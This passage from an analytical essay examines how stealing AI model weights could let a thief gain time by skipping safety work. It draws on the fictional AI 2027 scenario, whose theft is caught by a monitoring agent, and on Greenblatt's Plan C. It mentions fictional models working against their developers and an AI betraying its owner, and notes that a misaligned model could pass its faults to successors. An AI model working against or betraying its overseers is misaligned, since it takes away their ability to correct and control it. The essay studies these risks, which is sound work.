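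Greenblatt is uncertain about this too. In early 2025, his median guess was that full automation would make AI progress about 20 times as fast. He also gave a 25% chance that progress would be at most slightly faster than before, most likely because the AI researchers would spend their time waiting for chips.

If those who doubt that AI progress will speed up sharply are right, skipping safety work would still save a thief weeks per model generation, about as much as it does now. A developer that paused for two to nine months after a theft would lose only that much progress at the ordinary pace. A long pause would also be less necessary, because people would have more time to check each new model before the next one arrived.

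The intelligence-explosion paper gives no figure for how long adequate safety work would take. It does recommend that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period and requiring independent evaluation before a company uses a model internally. One reason is that a misaligned model could pass its faults on to its successors.

Both rules would create delays that a thief could ignore. But the paper also suggests isolated networks for some automated research, partly to prevent the theft of weights. Governments that adopted all these measures would make a theft more valuable but also harder.

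### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which China steals an American AI model, and the race that follows. The American company, OpenBrain, keeps its Agent-2 model for its own research. Chinese spies have worked inside the company for years, and in February 2027 they steal the model's weights. They use an insider's administrator access to copy about 4% of the file from each of some 25 servers, and finish in under two hours. An AI agent that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, so OpenBrain and the White House soon know about the theft.

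The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese company that gets Agent-2. The attacks do little damage because China has cut its main AI data centre off from the internet. DeepCent then needs some time to get the model running efficiently before it can speed up the company's research.

By the summer, DeepCent is advancing at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, while China has 10%, nearly all of which DeepCent uses. The story thus makes research speed roughly proportional to computing power. If speed grew with the square root instead, DeepCent would advance at 71% of OpenBrain's pace. By August, DeepCent is two months behind, and its research multiplier is 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25.

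The story does not attribute any of DeepCent's speed to skipping safety work, but its figures can be used to calculate how much time DeepCent would have to save that way to keep pace with OpenBrain. A generation that needs 120 days of work at human pace takes OpenBrain 4.8 days and DeepCent 12, so OpenBrain would have to spend 7.2 days per generation on safety work that DeepCent skipped. Careful checking could easily take that long, since people in the story need several days to check what OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, does in one day.

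In the autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. The story then splits into two endings, depending on how a committee of company and government officials decides to respond.

In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after superficial repairs, because DeepCent is only two months behind. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and humanity does not survive. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 and then shuts it down. It goes back to weaker models and trains new ones whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, so caution delays it by about four months, which is within the range of Greenblatt's Plan C.

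OpenBrain stays ahead in the slowdown ending because the government gives it the chips of other American companies. Officials had worked out in August that this would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. DeepCent, the thief, gains some ground by carelessly pressing on, but its own AI eventually betrays it.

The four-month slowdown and the betrayal are both plot choices. The story shows that its events are consistent with each other, but it gives no evidence that a real slowdown would take four months. Its authors have since moved some of their forecasts later.

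### Whether a thief could steal again

In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights only once. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so copying Agent-3, a file of about ten terabytes, would take more than three months. The change slows the company's research only slightly.

One of the story's authors later called the choice to include only one theft a toss-up. The main reasons for including only one were that OpenBrain and the US government could quickly make a second theft much harder, and that China was only two or three months behind, so another theft would gain it little.

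Greenblatt, who commented on the story before publication, thinks a second theft is more likely than not. Models may be smaller than the story assumes and owe more of their ability to reinforcement learning, so the thieves might need to steal only a compressed version of what that training added. Slow connections would then give less protection. He thinks the thieves would probably have got the full weights a second time as well. But an operation that takes months can happen only a few times before the race ends, and the story has only three main models before OpenBrain's security becomes good in December 2027.

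A thief that could steal every new model would have little need to build successors, so it would gain little by skipping safety work. Its progress would also depend on its victim's. According to the draft of Plan C, an early slowdown would be "basically free" if American companies cooperated with each other but could not protect their models, and China advanced mainly through leaks, because China would slow down too. American companies could then slow to the pace China would manage by itself and use the extra time for safety.

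A victim's caution would therefore help a thief most if the thief had plenty of chips and needed to steal only once. DeepCent, with half of OpenBrain's computing power, is closer to that position than any Chinese developer seems to be today.

### How the victim might react

In Plan C, the time for safety work comes out of the company's lead, and a theft removes that lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead when a thief takes its newest model. The thief has caught up, and the company can't pause without falling behind. If the thief works at half the company's speed, the company regains half a month of lead each month and needs a year to get its six months back.

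A company in this position might well cut its own safety work. In *AI 2027*, the theft strengthens the sense of an arms race, and by August the White House is focused entirely on winning it. The race ending follows from a two-month gap. Even the responsible company in Plan C is biased towards continuing, and accepts a large risk of takeover to improve its chances of winning.

Safety can also be a reason to hurry. Redwood Research notes that making a model more capable than anyone can confidently align might sometimes reduce the overall risk, for instance if the model could quickly slow rivals down. A victim that believed its thief was reckless would find this argument persuasive, whether or not it was right.

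If the victim dropped the same safety work as the thief, the thief would lose the advantage it gained by skipping that work. The thief would still have the stolen model, but both would be building successors that nobody had properly checked, which would be more dangerous than if only the thief were doing so.

The victim can react this way only if it knows about the theft. OpenBrain finds out because its thieves choose speed over secrecy. If a thief stayed hidden, the victim would remain cautious and the thief would get the full benefit of every delay, which gives the thief another reason to contain its own agents.

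A known theft can also slow the victim by prompting extra security. In the story, the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and the company loses some staff. The loss does only moderate harm, because AI already does so much of the work.

Real developers have sometimes slowed down even with rivals close behind, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. But neither company was reacting to a theft, and a foreign state with a copy of their best model would probably have worried them more than an American competitor did.
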